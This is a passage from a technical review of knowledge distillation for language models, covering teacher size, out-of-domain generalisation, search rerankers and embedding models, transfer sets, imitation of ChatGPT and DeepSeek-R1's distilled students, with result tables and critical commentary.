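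The benchmark gains from weak teachers are much less convincing. Lu and Liu highlight a 0.7B teacher trained on 30 billion tokens, which raised benchmark accuracy by 1.3% although it was smaller and less trained than the student. But many of these models scored about as well as random guessing on several of the fifteen benchmarks. Even the 8B teacher trained on 100 billion tokens scored within two points of chance on MMLU, ANLI, CommonsenseQA, LogiQA and MedMCQA. On CommonsenseQA, where chance is 20%, the baseline scored 18.9% and the weak teacher's student scored 20.6%, which counted as a 9% relative improvement.

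A fairer average uses only the eight benchmarks on which that 8B teacher beats guessing by at least ten points: ARC-Easy, SciQ, OpenBookQA, HellaSwag, PIQA, WinoGrande, Social IQa and RACE. On these, the 1.3% gain from the 0.7B teacher disappears. The 8B teacher trained on 100 billion tokens scored 62.3% and raised the student's average accuracy from 53.9% to 55.5%, closing about a fifth of the gap between student and teacher.

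### Teachers too strong for the student

The strongest teachers did not produce the best students, which fits the capacity gap. On out-of-domain text, the gain from the 8B teacher fell from 8.9% to 7.2% when the teacher's training text grew from 100 billion to 300 billion tokens, although the teacher's average perplexity had improved. Among teachers trained on 300 billion tokens, the 1.7B model gave the largest benchmark gain (4.3%), followed by the 3.8B (3.5%) and the 8B (2.8%).

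Part of the out-of-domain reversal occurred because the 8B teacher became slightly worse at code with the extra training, with a perplexity of 11.2 on CodeSearchNet instead of 10.6. But the teacher improved at foreign languages, and the student's gain there also shrank, so the teacher's own skill cannot explain the whole drop. The gain also fell on the eight collections of English prose and mathematics, from 4.5% to 3.7%. These differences are small and come from single training runs. Two 1.7B models that Lu and Liu trained without a teacher on the same number of tokens, but from different random seeds, differed by 5.5% on CodeSearchNet, though by less than 1% on the out-of-domain average.

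The benchmark reversal is weaker still. On the fifteen-benchmark average, the 8B teacher was most useful after only 30 billion tokens of training. On the average of the eight informative benchmarks, its gain instead rises from 2.1% at 30 billion tokens to 3.8% at 80 billion and 100 billion, then slips to 3.6% at 300 billion. The same-size 1.7B teacher also no longer ranks first, with a gain of 4.0% at 300 billion tokens against 4.6% for the 3.8B teacher. These results suggest that a much larger teacher brings little extra benefit, but they don't justify preferring an undertrained one.

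Lu and Liu repeated parts of the experiment with other students. With 50 billion training tokens for every model, an 8B student distilled from a 3.8B teacher lost 0.6% in-domain and gained 4.8% out-of-domain. A 0.5B student with the same design as Alibaba's Qwen3 models gained 3.2% in-domain and 6.1% out-of-domain from a 1.2B teacher. When teacher, student and baseline all trained on 300 billion tokens, the 1.7B student's gain from the 8B teacher shrank to 0.9% in-domain and 3.4% out-of-domain. That run used only α = 0.2, which is too low for a strong teacher, so the true decline is probably smaller. The direction of the decline agrees with Apple's finding that ordinary training catches up as the amount of training text grows.

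### Where in the text the gains occur

Mason-Williams and colleagues found that an uninformative teacher could help an image classifier as much as a real one. If the same were true of language models, distillation would transfer no knowledge. Lu and Liu tested this on about 500,000 tokens from FineWeb-Edu, C4 and Wikipedia, sorting the tokens by how uncertain the baseline was about each one.

With each teacher at its best α, perplexity improved by at most about 1% on the easiest tokens and by 4% to 12% on the hardest. Label smoothing, which flattens the target probabilities in the same way as the uninformative teacher, should instead help most on easy tokens, where a model is most likely to be overconfident. The researchers derived that pattern from a formula and did not train a model with label smoothing, but the contrast is still decent evidence that the teacher's particular probabilities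 matter.

Lu and Liu also checked whether each model ranked the correct token among its ten most likely. On the 2% to 5% of tokens where the teacher did and the baseline did not, the student's perplexity was 30% to 40% better than the baseline's. Where the baseline did and the teacher did not, the student's perplexity was 55% to 65% worse. They attribute the improvement to new information from the teacher and the deterioration to copying the teacher's mistakes.

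Both numbers are probably inflated. If we select the tokens on which one model did badly, almost any other model will look better on them, and it will look worse on the tokens where the first model did well. A second baseline trained from another random seed would show how much of the effect comes from this selection, but the analysis compares the baseline only with distilled students. The sorting by uncertainty avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on whether the baseline was right.

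### Two disagreements with Apple's results

Busbridge and colleagues found that a teacher affects its student only through its loss. Lu and Liu agree as far as in-domain text is concerned. When α was high, their four sizes of teacher fell on nearly the same curve, so the teacher's loss predicted the in-domain gain whatever its size. Out-of-domain, each size followed its own curve. Three teachers with almost equal perplexities show the difference:

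| Teacher | Teacher's perplexity in-domain | Gain in-domain | Gain out-of-domain | Gain on XQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, 30 billion tokens | 10.0 | 3.2% | 5.4% | 11% |
| 3.8B, 50 billion tokens | 10.3 | 3.0% | 6.1% | 16% |
| 1.7B, 300 billion tokens | 10.2 | 3.3% | 7.6% | 22% |

Lu and Liu attribute this to the breadth of text that the smaller teachers had trained on. The results in foreign languages support this explanation, since the three teachers' perplexities on XQuAD were 9.6, 8.4 and 6.1, in the same order as the gains. The results on code fit it less well, because all three teachers had a perplexity of about 15 on CodeSearchNet but the students gained 11%, 13% and 16%. The 1.7B teacher is also the same size as the student, which may make its predictions easier to copy. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because among teachers of equal loss the smaller ones always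 trained on more text.

The Apple study had no out-of-domain perplexities to predict, so there is little contradiction here. Apple's rule still works for choosing a teacher when the student will mostly handle familiar text. For a general-purpose student, a developer choosing between two teachers of equal loss should probably pick the one trained on more text, which usually also takes less compute to run.

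The studies also disagree about mixing real text into the loss. Lu and Liu found it helpful for almost every teacher, but Apple's researchers did not. Some of the advantage Lu and Liu found is automatic, because they report the best of six settings, and one of those is α = 1, which uses no real text. The rest of the advantage is largest for poor teachers. For 8B teachers trained on at least 50 billion tokens, dropping the real text reduced the in-domain gain by less than one percentage point.

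Apple's comparison included no teachers that poor. Its teachers had 546 million to 7.75 billion parameters and were all trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, whereas the 8B teacher with 10 billion tokens was trained on little more than one. Tuning may also contribute. Busbridge and colleagues used a scheme that lets one learning rate suit models of different sizes. Lu and Liu used the same peak learning rate for every model without such a scheme, which may have suited some sizes better than others.

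Mixing real text with the teacher's signal seems to matter more out of domain, even with a good teacher. For the 8B teacher trained on 100 billion tokens, the teacher's signal alone gave 7.3%, while the best mixture gave 8.9%. This is a reason to keep some real text in the loss when training a general-purpose student.

### Longer training and bigger students

In *Pre-training Distillation for Large Language Models*, Peng, Lv and colleagues (2024) distilled Zhipu AI's GLM-4 models with 9 billion and 32 billion parameters into students of five sizes. Each student trained on 100 billion tokens and then briefly on instructions. Without this second step, the smaller students would have scored close to chance. The table shows average accuracy on eight tests of English, Chinese and mathematics.

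| Student | No teacher | 9B teacher | 32B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 330M | 32.6 | 32.1 | 31.6 |
| 670M | 33.6 | 33.8 | 34.2 |
| 1.9B | 37.7 | 38.3 | 37.9 |
| 3.8B | 42.0 | 44.9 | 42.9 |
| 6.8B | 44.9 | 48.0 | 47.4 |

Four of the five students did worse with the 32B teacher than with the 9B one, and only the two largest gained much from either. Peng and colleagues conclude that distillation works when the student is at least about a tenth of the teacher's size. In the Apple experiments, by contrast, the smallest students benefited most reliably in short training runs. The tests may explain the difference, because Peng's 330M and 670M students scored near chance on MMLU and on C-Eval, its Chinese counterpart, so better predictions could hardly have raised their accuracy. Peng's paper gives no scores for the teachers, so we can't calculate how much of the gap between student and teacher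 was closed.

The gains lasted through a longer run with the 9B teacher. After 500 billion tokens, the 3.8B student averaged 53.7, compared with 50.2 for its baseline, and led by 5.5 points on MMLU and 6.9 on GSM8K. Under Apple's law, such a lead should eventually vanish, but 500 billion tokens is not a very long run for a model of this size. The teacher was also a finished commercial model, and developers train such models on trillions of tokens, so it had probably learned from much text that the students never saw. Busbridge and colleagues did not test that situation.

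Peng and colleagues agree with Lu and Liu on mixing the teacher's signal with the ordinary loss. Their 1.9B student did best with α at 0.9, averaging 39.1, against 38.3 with the teacher's signal alone. But single runs in this study are noisy. Keeping the teacher's 20, 50 or 100 most likely tokens gave averages of 38.2, 39.6 and 38.3, which show no consistent trend. This truncation, which cut storage from 58.6 petabytes to 15 terabytes, may explain why real text helped, since Busbridge and colleagues found that truncated probabilities made students worse unless they added the ordinary loss.

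Changing α during training had a larger effect. Peng and colleagues raised it to 1 over the first 10% of training, held it there, and returned it to 0 in the last 1%, with a matching schedule for the learning rate. The student averaged 40.7, against 38.2 for a baseline with the same learning-rate schedule. This resembles Busbridge and colleagues' suggestion, based on their law, that a developer might distill first and then switch to ordinary training.

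### Choosing the text instead of copying the probabilities

*MiniPLM* (Gu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) gave the baseline the same training compute as the distilled student. The students had 200 million, 500 million and 1.2 billion parameters and were trained on the Pile, a mixed collection of text, with a 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen model as the teacher. Running the teacher used part of the compute budget, so the distilled students trained on less text. With compute counted as before, the smallest student trained on only about a quarter as much text as its baseline.

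Averaged over nine zero-shot tests, the three student sizes scored 39.9, 43.6 and 45.4 with ordinary distillation and 39.9, 43.2 and 44.9 without a teacher. Matching the baseline with a quarter of the text saves considerable data but does not improve performance. Gu and colleagues also measured loss on DCLM, a carefully filtered web collection that no student trained on. Extrapolating to a trillion tokens, they predicted that distillation would make loss there slightly worse for the 200M student (3.39 against 3.35), leave it unchanged for the 500M student and improve it slightly for the 1.2B student (2.95 against 2.98).

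Their alternative uses the teacher only to select text. They trained a tiny reference model of 104 million parameters, then scored each passage *x* in 100 billion tokens of the Pile by

$$\log \frac{p_{\text{teacher}}(x)}{p_{\text{reference}}(x)}$$

and kept the half with the highest scores. A passage that both models find easy scores near zero, and so does not rank highly. One that the teacher finds less likely than the tiny model does is probably noise and gets a negative score. The highest scores go to passages that the teacher predicts well and the tiny model does not, which are hard but learnable. The students trained on the selected text with the ordinary loss and never received the teacher's probabilities.

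This method beat both alternatives at every size, with averages of 41.3, 44.8 and 46.6, and gave the lowest loss on DCLM. It also worked for students whose vocabulary differs from the teacher's, which ordinary distillation does not allow without extra methods. However, the comparison leaves out the compute for scoring the text. Running the teacher over 100 billion tokens takes about six times as much compute as training the 200M student, and about as much as training the 1.2B one. The method is therefore worth the compute mainly when many students share the selected text.

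Because these students improved without training on the teacher's probabilities, some of the benefit of a teacher may come from concentrating training on useful passages. A large enough student also benefits from combining the selected text with the teacher's probabilities. At equal training compute, the combination raised the 1.2B student's average to 48.1 but lowered the 200M student's from 41.3 to 40.7.

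## Tests of finished search and language-understanding models on new subjects

Developers seldom use a pretrained student without first fine-tuning it for a task such as search, usually on one large labelled collection. People then use it on subjects that the collection barely covers. Search is useful for testing whether distillation loses knowledge, because researchers have built test collections in many fields and search engine developers have a strong reason to use small models.

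### How a reranker orders search results

Many search engines work in two stages. First, a fast method picks perhaps a thousand candidates from the whole collection. This is often BM25, a formula that scores a document by how often it contains the query's words, giving more weight to rare words. Then a language model called a reranker reads the query together with each candidate and scores its relevance, and the engine sorts the candidates by score. A reranker can treat "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" as synonyms, which BM25 cannot. But it has to run once for every candidate, so its size greatly affects how much computation each search takes.

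Most researchers train rerankers on MS MARCO, a set of web queries with 8.8 million passages from Microsoft's Bing search engine. They usually score the results with nDCG@10, which looks at the first ten:

$$\text{DCG@10} = \sum_{i=1}^{10} \frac{r_i}{\log_2(i+1)}$$

Here *r_i* is the relevance of the result in position *i*. Dividing by the DCG of the best possible order gives nDCG, which runs from 0 to 1. If only one document is relevant, a reranker scores 1 for ranking it first, 0.63 for second, 0.29 for tenth and 0 for anything lower. On MS MARCO, many papers instead use MRR@10, which gives 1 for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on.

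### A distilled reranker on eighteen unfamiliar collections

In *No Parameter Left Behind*, Rosa, Bonifacio and colleagues (2022) compared MiniLM, a distilled model with 22 million parameters, with three sizes of monoT5, an undistilled reranker built on Google's T5 language model. All four had learned to rank from MS MARCO. The researchers tested them zero-shot on BEIR, a benchmark of 18 collections on subjects including medicine, finance, science and news. Each model reordered the 1,000 documents that BM25 had picked. The scores below are MRR@10 for MS MARCO and nDCG@10 for the rest.

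| Test | BM25 | MiniLM (22M) | monoT5 (60M) | monoT5 (220M) | monoT5 (3B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO (in-domain) | 0.187 | 0.390 | 0.357 | 0.381 | 0.398 |
| BEIR average (zero-shot) | 0.433 | 0.489 | 0.426 | 0.478 | 0.532 |
| Finance (FiQA) | 0.236 | 0.360 | 0.338 | 0.414 | 0.514 |
| Scientific claims (SciFact) | 0.679 | 0.681 | 0.696 | 0.736 | 0.777 |
| COVID-19 research (TREC-COVID) | 0.595 | 0.719 | 0.693 | 0.778 | 0.795 |
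| Counterarguments (ArguAna) | 0.530 | 0.502 | 0.127 | 0.195 | 0.380 |

The 3B model's advantage over MiniLM was small on web queries but much larger on new subjects. MiniLM reached 98% of the larger model's score in-domain and 92% of its zero-shot average. But BM25 alone reached 81% of that average, so the gain over BM25 better measures what the rerankers contribute. MiniLM had 96% of the larger model's gain on MS MARCO but only about 56% on BEIR. It had 45% in finance, and on scientific claims it hardly improved on BM25.

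In zero-shot tests, MiniLM nearly matches the 220M monoT5, which is impressive for a model a tenth of its size, but it does not outperform it in general. Its average is higher, which Rosa and colleagues take as a sign that it kept some ability to generalise, but that lead depends on ArguAna, where the query is an argument and the reranker has to find its best counterargument. MiniLM beat even the 3B model there, but BM25 beat all four rerankers, so the monoT5 models were probably ranking in a way that didn't suit the task. On the other 17 collections, the 220M model averages 0.495 and MiniLM 0.488.

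It is unclear how much of this is due to distillation, because monoT5-3B was not MiniLM's teacher. MiniLM was distilled during pretraining and learned to rank later, from MS MARCO. There is also no undistilled baseline of the same size. The closest model, the 60M monoT5, has a different design and did worse than BM25 on BEIR despite being nearly three times the size of MiniLM. The experiment shows that a small distilled model can look equal to a large one on familiar queries and fall well behind on new subjects, but not whether a small model trained without a teacher would have fallen further behind.

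MiniLM's speed advantage also shrinks when the 3B model reranks fewer documents. On one A100 graphics processor, MiniLM took 0.64 seconds to rerank 1,000 documents, and the 3B model took 14.63 seconds. But the 3B model took only 0.73 seconds to rerank BM25's top 50, and it still averaged 0.515 on BEIR, keeping 83% of its full gain over BM25. A search engine with time to run MiniLM on 1,000 documents can therefore get better zero-shot results by running the 3B model on 50. Reranking time grows in proportion to the number of documents, so MiniLM should need only about 0.03 seconds for 50, which makes it the only option when the time limit is much tighter.

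### Rerankers trained with and without a teacher

Xu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation versus Contrastive Learning*, supplied the missing baseline. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 teacher on MS MARCO's relevance labels, then trained smaller Qwen2.5 models on the same queries and passages. Some of the smaller models learned from the labels, and others learned to match the teacher's scores for each query's candidate passages, using a KL loss. The table gives MRR@10 on MS MARCO and average nDCG@10 on 13 BEIR collections, both multiplied by 100. The teacher scored 44.8 and 56.5.

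| Student | MS MARCO, no teacher | MS MARCO, distilled | BEIR, no teacher | BEIR, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 42.1 | 43.5 | 53.3 | 53.1 |
| 1.5B | 43.5 | 43.9 | 55.3 | 56.7 |
| 3B | 43.9 | 44.7 | 56.2 | 57.6 |

The 0.5B student closed about half of the gap to the teacher in-domain and none of it on BEIR. It improved on seven of the 13 collections, including scientific claims, but lost six points on Touché-2020, a collection of arguments, and three on finance. The two larger students slightly outperformed the teacher on BEIR. Xu and colleagues attribute this to one collection, Quora, where the task is to find duplicate questions. They report that without Quora the teacher leads the 3B student by 56.2 to 55.5. However, the teacher's scores on the other 12 collections average 54.6, not 56.2, so the 3B student was ahead there too.

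These results differ from those of 2022. With a teacher only two to five times its size, a student lost nothing on new subjects and gained more from distillation than from the labels. The smallest student improved on familiar queries, but the gain did not carry over to new subjects, much as with MiniLM. The benefit also depended on the teacher being larger than the student. A 7B student matched its 7B teacher on MS MARCO but scored 0.7 points lower on BEIR.

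The researchers repeated the comparison with a more varied training set of 649,000 examples from seven collections, six of which belong to BEIR. Distillation now added only 0.5 points to the 0.5B student's average and 0.2 to the 3B student's. With more training data, the models trained on labels overtook the distilled ones on the seven training collections, but the distilled models stayed ahead on seven unseen ones. This fits the pretraining experiments, in which ordinary training caught up in-domain given enough text and Lu and Liu found larger gains out-of-domain.

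A larger study found less benefit from teachers. Morand, Vast and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Encoder-only Cross-Encoders*, fine-tuned nine pretrained models on MS MARCO with six training objectives, three times each, for 162 runs. The nine included a 33-million-parameter MiniLM and Ettin-32M, a model of almost the same size whose developers did not use a teacher. The table gives nDCG@10 for the runs in which the models learned to rank from labels alone, so any distillation happened in pretraining.

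| Model | MS MARCO | BEIR (13 collections) | LoTTE (specialist web searches) | Robust04 (news) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM (33M, distilled) | 0.469 | 0.500 | 0.521 | 0.489 |
| Ettin-32M | 0.439 | 0.469 | 0.507 | 0.410 |
| BERT (110M) | 0.465 | 0.503 | 0.505 | 0.483 |
| ELECTRA (110M) | 0.477 | 0.507 | 0.548 | 0.499 |

MiniLM outperformed Ettin-32M by about as much on BEIR as in-domain, and by much more on news. It also matched BERT, a model three times its size, on every test. So a distilled starting point can keep its advantage after fine-tuning and on new subjects. But Ettin also has a newer design and was trained on different text, so we can't attribute the whole difference to distillation.

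Morand and colleagues also tested teachers during fine-tuning, including RankZephyr, a large language model that ranked 50 passages for each of about 10,000 queries. Students that learned from its rankings generally did worse than models trained on labels with hard negatives, which are irrelevant passages that an earlier search model had ranked highly. One 150-million-parameter model scored 0.56 out-of-domain when trained with a simple loss and hard negatives, and 0.53 when trained on RankZephyr's rankings.

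An older teacher, an ensemble of three BERT-like rerankers, did better. For all nine starting models, its students scored higher on BEIR than models trained on labels with hard negatives, by about 0.013 on average, but none scored higher on MS MARCO. On LoTTE the two methods were about even. The BEIR result deserves some caution because the researchers used a small sample of BEIR to decide when to stop training.

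Morand and colleagues say that their results contradict those of Xu and colleagues, but the two experiments tested different things. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, the teacher scored exactly the passages that the baseline trained on. In Morand and colleagues' experiment, the distilled and baseline models also differed in their passages, number of queries and loss, though a follow-up with three models matched some of these. Neither study found a gain of more than a few points, and a better choice of negatives can help as much as a teacher.

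### Embedding models

A reranker processes the query and the document together. An embedding model turns each text separately into a list of numbers, called a vector, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The search engine can compute the document vectors in advance and then run the model only once per query.

In *LEAF*, Vujanic and Rückstieß (2025) trained a 23-million-parameter embedding model at the database company MongoDB to reproduce the vectors of a 109-million-parameter teacher. Training minimized the distance between the two models' vectors for the same text. The teacher's developers had already trained a 23-million-parameter model with the same procedure and data as the teacher, which provides a reasonable baseline of the same size as the student. The scores are nDCG@10, multiplied by 100.

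| BEIR collection | Baseline | Student | Teacher | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 14 | 50.9 | 53.9 | 56.1 | 58% |
| Nutrition and health (NFCorpus) | 30.9 | 35.8 | 36.2 | 92% |
| Scientific claims (SciFact) | 64.5 | 70.0 | 71.6 | 77% |
| Finance (FiQA) | 34.5 | 38.4 | 42.4 | 49% |
| COVID-19 research (TREC-COVID) | 79.4 | 80.3 | 84.6 | 17% |

The student kept 96% of the teacher's average score, and by the stricter measure it closed more than half of the gap, compared with about a sixth for Lu and Liu's students on law, medicine and science. One likely reason is that this teacher was less than five times as large as its student. Another is that finding the right document probably takes less detailed knowledge than predicting its next word. The transfer set was also broad, with news, web pages, shopping questions and 272,000 biomedical questions, so some of these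 subjects were not entirely new to the student.

The student ran about seven times as fast as the teacher on an ordinary server processor. The two models' vectors are compatible, so a search engine can use the teacher for documents and the student for queries. This raised the average to 54.8, closing 75% of the gap, without extra computation per query.

A second student had to cover several tasks, including classification and judging how similar two sentences are. The student kept 96% of its 335-million-parameter teacher's overall score but only 85% of its retrieval score (47.3 against 55.4). The 23-million-parameter model that had served as the baseline was built for search and scored 52.7 on retrieval without this teacher.

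Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) used their *TALAS* method to distill a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 embedding model into a 22-million-parameter MiniLM, and tested the result on both familiar and unfamiliar material. Their main baseline was the same small model trained without a teacher, by a method that pulls together two slightly different encodings of the same sentence. Averaged over three in-domain tests, the baseline scored 60.6, the student 67.9 and the teacher 72.7, so distillation closed 61% of the gap between baseline and teacher. Over six out-of-domain tests, the scores were 72.9, 78.2 and 82.6, so it closed 55%.

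Dao and colleagues' own method gave the best of those results. The five older distillation methods they ran on the same pair closed between 2% and 34% of the out-of-domain gap and between 15% and 50% of the in-domain gap. Four of the five closed a smaller share out-of-domain than in-domain, and the fifth closed about a third of both gaps. Dao and colleagues also changed the optimiser to favour solutions that are less sensitive to small parameter changes, so not all of their method's gain comes from the teacher.

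### The effect of the transfer set

A developer who knows which subject the student will handle can distill it on text like the teacher's own training data, where the teacher is most reliable, or on text about the new subject, which the student needs to learn. Peris, Gojayev and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge Distillation Transfer Sets and their Impact on Downstream NLU Tasks*, tested both options for a voice assistant at Amazon.

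One study distilled a teacher with 170 million parameters, trained on Wikipedia and other web text in many languages, into students with 17 million parameters. The transfer sets contained only this kind of generic text, only transcribed commands to a voice assistant, or a mixture with 30% commands. For some students, the researchers first trained the teacher further on the same transfer set. They also pretrained a baseline of the same size as the students on generic text without a teacher. Finally, they fine-tuned every model on labelled commands in German, French, Italian and Spanish.

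One task was to sort each command into one of 26 domains, such as music or shopping. The table gives the percentage improvement over the baseline in F1, a score that falls when a model misses a domain's commands or wrongly assigns others to it. The ranges cover the four languages, and "rare commands" are those occurring at most three times in the test data. The figures in the first row are differences between the paper's two sets of comparisons.

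| Transfer set | All commands | Rare commands |
|---|---|---|
| Generic text | 0.0–0.1% | 0.0–0.2% |
| 70% generic text, 30% commands | 0.2–0.3% | 0.4–0.6% |
| Commands only | 0.5–0.6% | 1.1–1.2% |
| Commands only, with the teacher adapted to them | 0.8% | 1.5–1.6% |

Nearly all of the improvement came from distilling on the assistant's own commands rather than on generic text, even though the teacher's predictions on the commands were probably noisier. The gains were small, as expected after fine-tuning on plenty of labels, but about twice as large on rare commands, where labels are scarce. On a second task, identifying what the user wants and picking out names and dates, distilling on generic text helped more. It reduced errors by roughly 0.4% in French, 1.2% in German and 2.1% in Italian, and switching to commands reduced them by a further 0.6% to 1.3%.

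Peris and colleagues conclude that "target domain data still trumps teacher knowledge". Their experiment supports using such data in practice, but it doesn't show why the commands helped. The ordinary loss for filling in hidden words had a quarter of the weight in the training loss, so students trained on commands learned directly from them as well as from the teacher. The experiment had no baseline pretrained on the commands without a teacher, and such a baseline might have gained almost as much. The results with the adapted teacher are better evidence that the teacher mattered, because it produced better students from exactly the same text than the unadapted one did.

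In three of the four languages, the domains whose commands were least similar to generic text gained most from the switch. The researchers measured similarity only by comparing the words in the texts. German was the exception, possibly because most of its domains were so unlike generic text that their similarity to it varied little.

Adapting the teacher also helps with larger models. Busbridge and colleagues had expected problems when developers distill a downloaded teacher on text of their own choosing, and *Sparse Logit Sampling* (2025) reported such a problem with Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. A 300-million-parameter student trained on FineWeb-Edu scored 40.1 on zero-shot tests without a teacher and 40.2 with Llama 3 as the teacher. After the researchers trained Llama 3 further on 50 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, the student scored 41.1. Training the teacher takes about 27 times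 as much compute per token as training the student, so adapting it makes sense mainly when several students will share it.

General distillation can also prepare a student to learn a specialised subject. *GreenLeaf Law Embed Tiny* (Saka, 2026) describes a 0.6-billion-parameter embedding model for legal search from the company JudicialMind. The original small model scored 48.9 on a benchmark of legal collections. Distilling a larger model's general knowledge into it raised the score only to 52.3, although the student kept 94% of its teacher's performance on general tests. Fine-tuning on 3.4 million legal examples without distillation gave 65.9, and doing both gave 75.1. Distillation therefore added little legal skill by itself but made the legal training about nine points more effective. These are the company's figures for its own product, and repeated runs would make them more convincing.

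How much a teacher model should be adapted to a new subject depends on the student's task. Zhang (2025), in *Enhancing knowledge distillation in large language models via domain adaptation*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 teacher on biomedical text, saved it after 2,000, 5,000, 7,500 and 10,000 steps, and distilled each version into students with 1.3 billion parameters. For PubMedQA, where the model must reason from a research abstract to an answer, the best teachers had become moderately more certain of their predictions. For questions whose answers can be copied from the text, heavily adapted teachers worked better. A developer therefore has to test several versions of the teacher on the student's intended task.

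## Experiments that train small models on a larger model's answers

Most of the student models discussed so far learned from a teacher's probabilities, scores or vectors. A developer who wants to copy a closed model such as ChatGPT usually has only its written answers, and fine-tunes a smaller model on those. Anybody with an account can collect these answers, and the two models need not share a vocabulary or architecture. But the choice of questions determines which subjects the training covers.

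### Imitating ChatGPT

In early 2023 several groups fine-tuned small open models on ChatGPT's answers and reported results close to ChatGPT's. Vicuna's developers claimed that their model reached 90% of ChatGPT's quality. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) checked such claims by building their own imitation models. They fine-tuned GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, and Meta's LLaMA, with 7 and 13 billion, on between 300,000 and 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output. The main collection combined about 50,000 conversations that users had posted online, 27,000 answers from a research dataset and 10,000 exchanges from public chat servers.

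About 70 crowd workers then compared the imitation models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which model had written which. They rated roughly 70% of the imitation models' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. GPT-4 gave similar ratings. The researchers had left out prompts about code because crowd workers could not judge the answers reliably.

On MMLU (exam questions), HumanEval (programming) and Natural Questions (factual questions), the imitation models did no better than the pretrained models they started from, and sometimes worse. Adding more ChatGPT conversations did not help. Training on a narrow set of questions worked much better. The researchers had ChatGPT write about 6,000 questions similar to ten examples from Natural Questions, with brief answers. The table gives accuracy on Natural Questions, where ChatGPT scored 31.

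| Model | No imitation | Trained on broad conversations | Trained on similar questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |

Narrow training closed 36% of the gap to ChatGPT for the smaller model and 64% for the larger one. Broad training widened the gap by almost half for both models.

The 6,000 questions probably taught the models few of the facts in the test. More likely, LLaMA already contained many of the answers and learned to give them in the short form the benchmark requires. The benchmark counts only exact matches, so a model that has learned ChatGPT's conversational style can lose points on facts it still retains. Gudibande and colleagues also attribute the drops to a conflict between conversational training data and the benchmarks. The table therefore probably exaggerates both the knowledge gained from narrow training and the knowledge lost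 from broad training.

A simpler explanation for the crowd workers' ratings is that the models had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original LLaMA also did so 13% of the time, compared with 81% for the model trained on 150 million tokens and 83% for ChatGPT itself when it answered a second time. GPT-4 judged 57% of LLaMA's answers to have an authoritative tone before imitation training and 98% after. When asked how one family of learning algorithms improves on another, the imitation model gave an overview, a list of differences and a summary, as ChatGPT had, but its explanation was entirely wrong, which a crowd worker who doesn't know the subject would be unlikely to notice.

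Gudibande and colleagues conclude that a model gets nearly all its knowledge from pretraining, and that fine-tuning mostly teaches it to use what it already has. Their imitation data was about a thousand times smaller than a pretraining set. They argue that matching ChatGPT broadly would take either a far larger and more varied collection of answers or a better pretrained model to start from. They have good evidence that a better pretrained model helps, because scores rose steadily from the 1.5-billion-parameter model to the 13-billion one. Their claim about a larger collection is an extrapolation, since they trained on nothing close to that much data.

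### DeepSeek-R1's students

The Chinese company DeepSeek got much better results in January 2025, using its reasoning model R1 as the teacher. R1 has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek trained it largely by reinforcement learning, which has a model attempt problems with checkable answers and strengthens the behaviour that led to correct ones. R1 learned to write out thousands of tokens of reasoning before answering, checking its steps and trying other approaches.

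The company then fine-tuned six smaller open models on 800,000 samples of R1's output, with no reinforcement learning (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) lists five of the six: four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The table compares the Qwen students with R1 and with GPT-4o, a 2024 model that does not write long reasoning. AIME and MATH-500 are sets of competition mathematics problems, GPQA has graduate-level science questions with four choices each, and LiveCodeBench has programming problems.

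| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 79.8 | 97.3 | 65.9 | 71.5 |
| 32B student | 72.6 | 94.3 | 57.2 | 62.1 |
| 14B student | 69.7 | 93.9 | 53.1 | 59.1 |
| 7B student | 55.5 | 92.8 | 37.6 | 49.1 |
| 1.5B student | 28.9 | 83.9 | 16.9 | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o | 9.3 | 74.6 | 32.9 | 49.9 |

The 32B student scored seven to nine points below R1 on the three harder tests. Even the 1.5B student beat GPT-4o at mathematics, but it solved only half as many programming problems as GPT-4o and did far worse in science. On GPQA, where guessing scores 25%, its lead over guessing was about a fifth of R1's. It scored 86% as high as R1 on MATH-500 and 36% as high on the harder AIME.

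DeepSeek also trained a 32B Qwen2.5 model by reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps without R1's answers. This serves as a same-size baseline:

| Test | Baseline (32B) | Student (32B) | R1 | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.0 | 72.6 | 79.8 | 78% |
| LiveCodeBench | 40.2 | 57.2 | 65.9 | 66% |
| MATH-500 | 91.6 | 94.3 | 97.3 | 47% |
| GPQA | 55.0 | 62.1 | 71.5 | 43% |

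These shares are much larger than those in the pretraining experiments. DeepSeek explains that reinforcement learning depends heavily on the size of the model. In its early attempts, a 7-billion-parameter model began repeating itself as its answers grew longer and made no meaningful progress on AIME. A large model can discover useful ways of reasoning that a small model would struggle to find alone but can learn from examples.

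The baseline differs from the student in its training method as well as its lack of a teacher. A better comparison would be a model fine-tuned on the same problems with solutions written by people. The baseline that was used may also have learned indirectly from other models. DeepSeek found many answers generated by OpenAI's models among the web pages it used to pretrain R1's base model, and other developers' web data probably contains them too. To rule this out, the company repeated the reinforcement learning on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 mathematics model released in August 2024, before the first reasoning model came out. That model reached 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for an ordinary instruction-trained version. The distilled 7B student, built on a newer Qwen, scored 55.5%.

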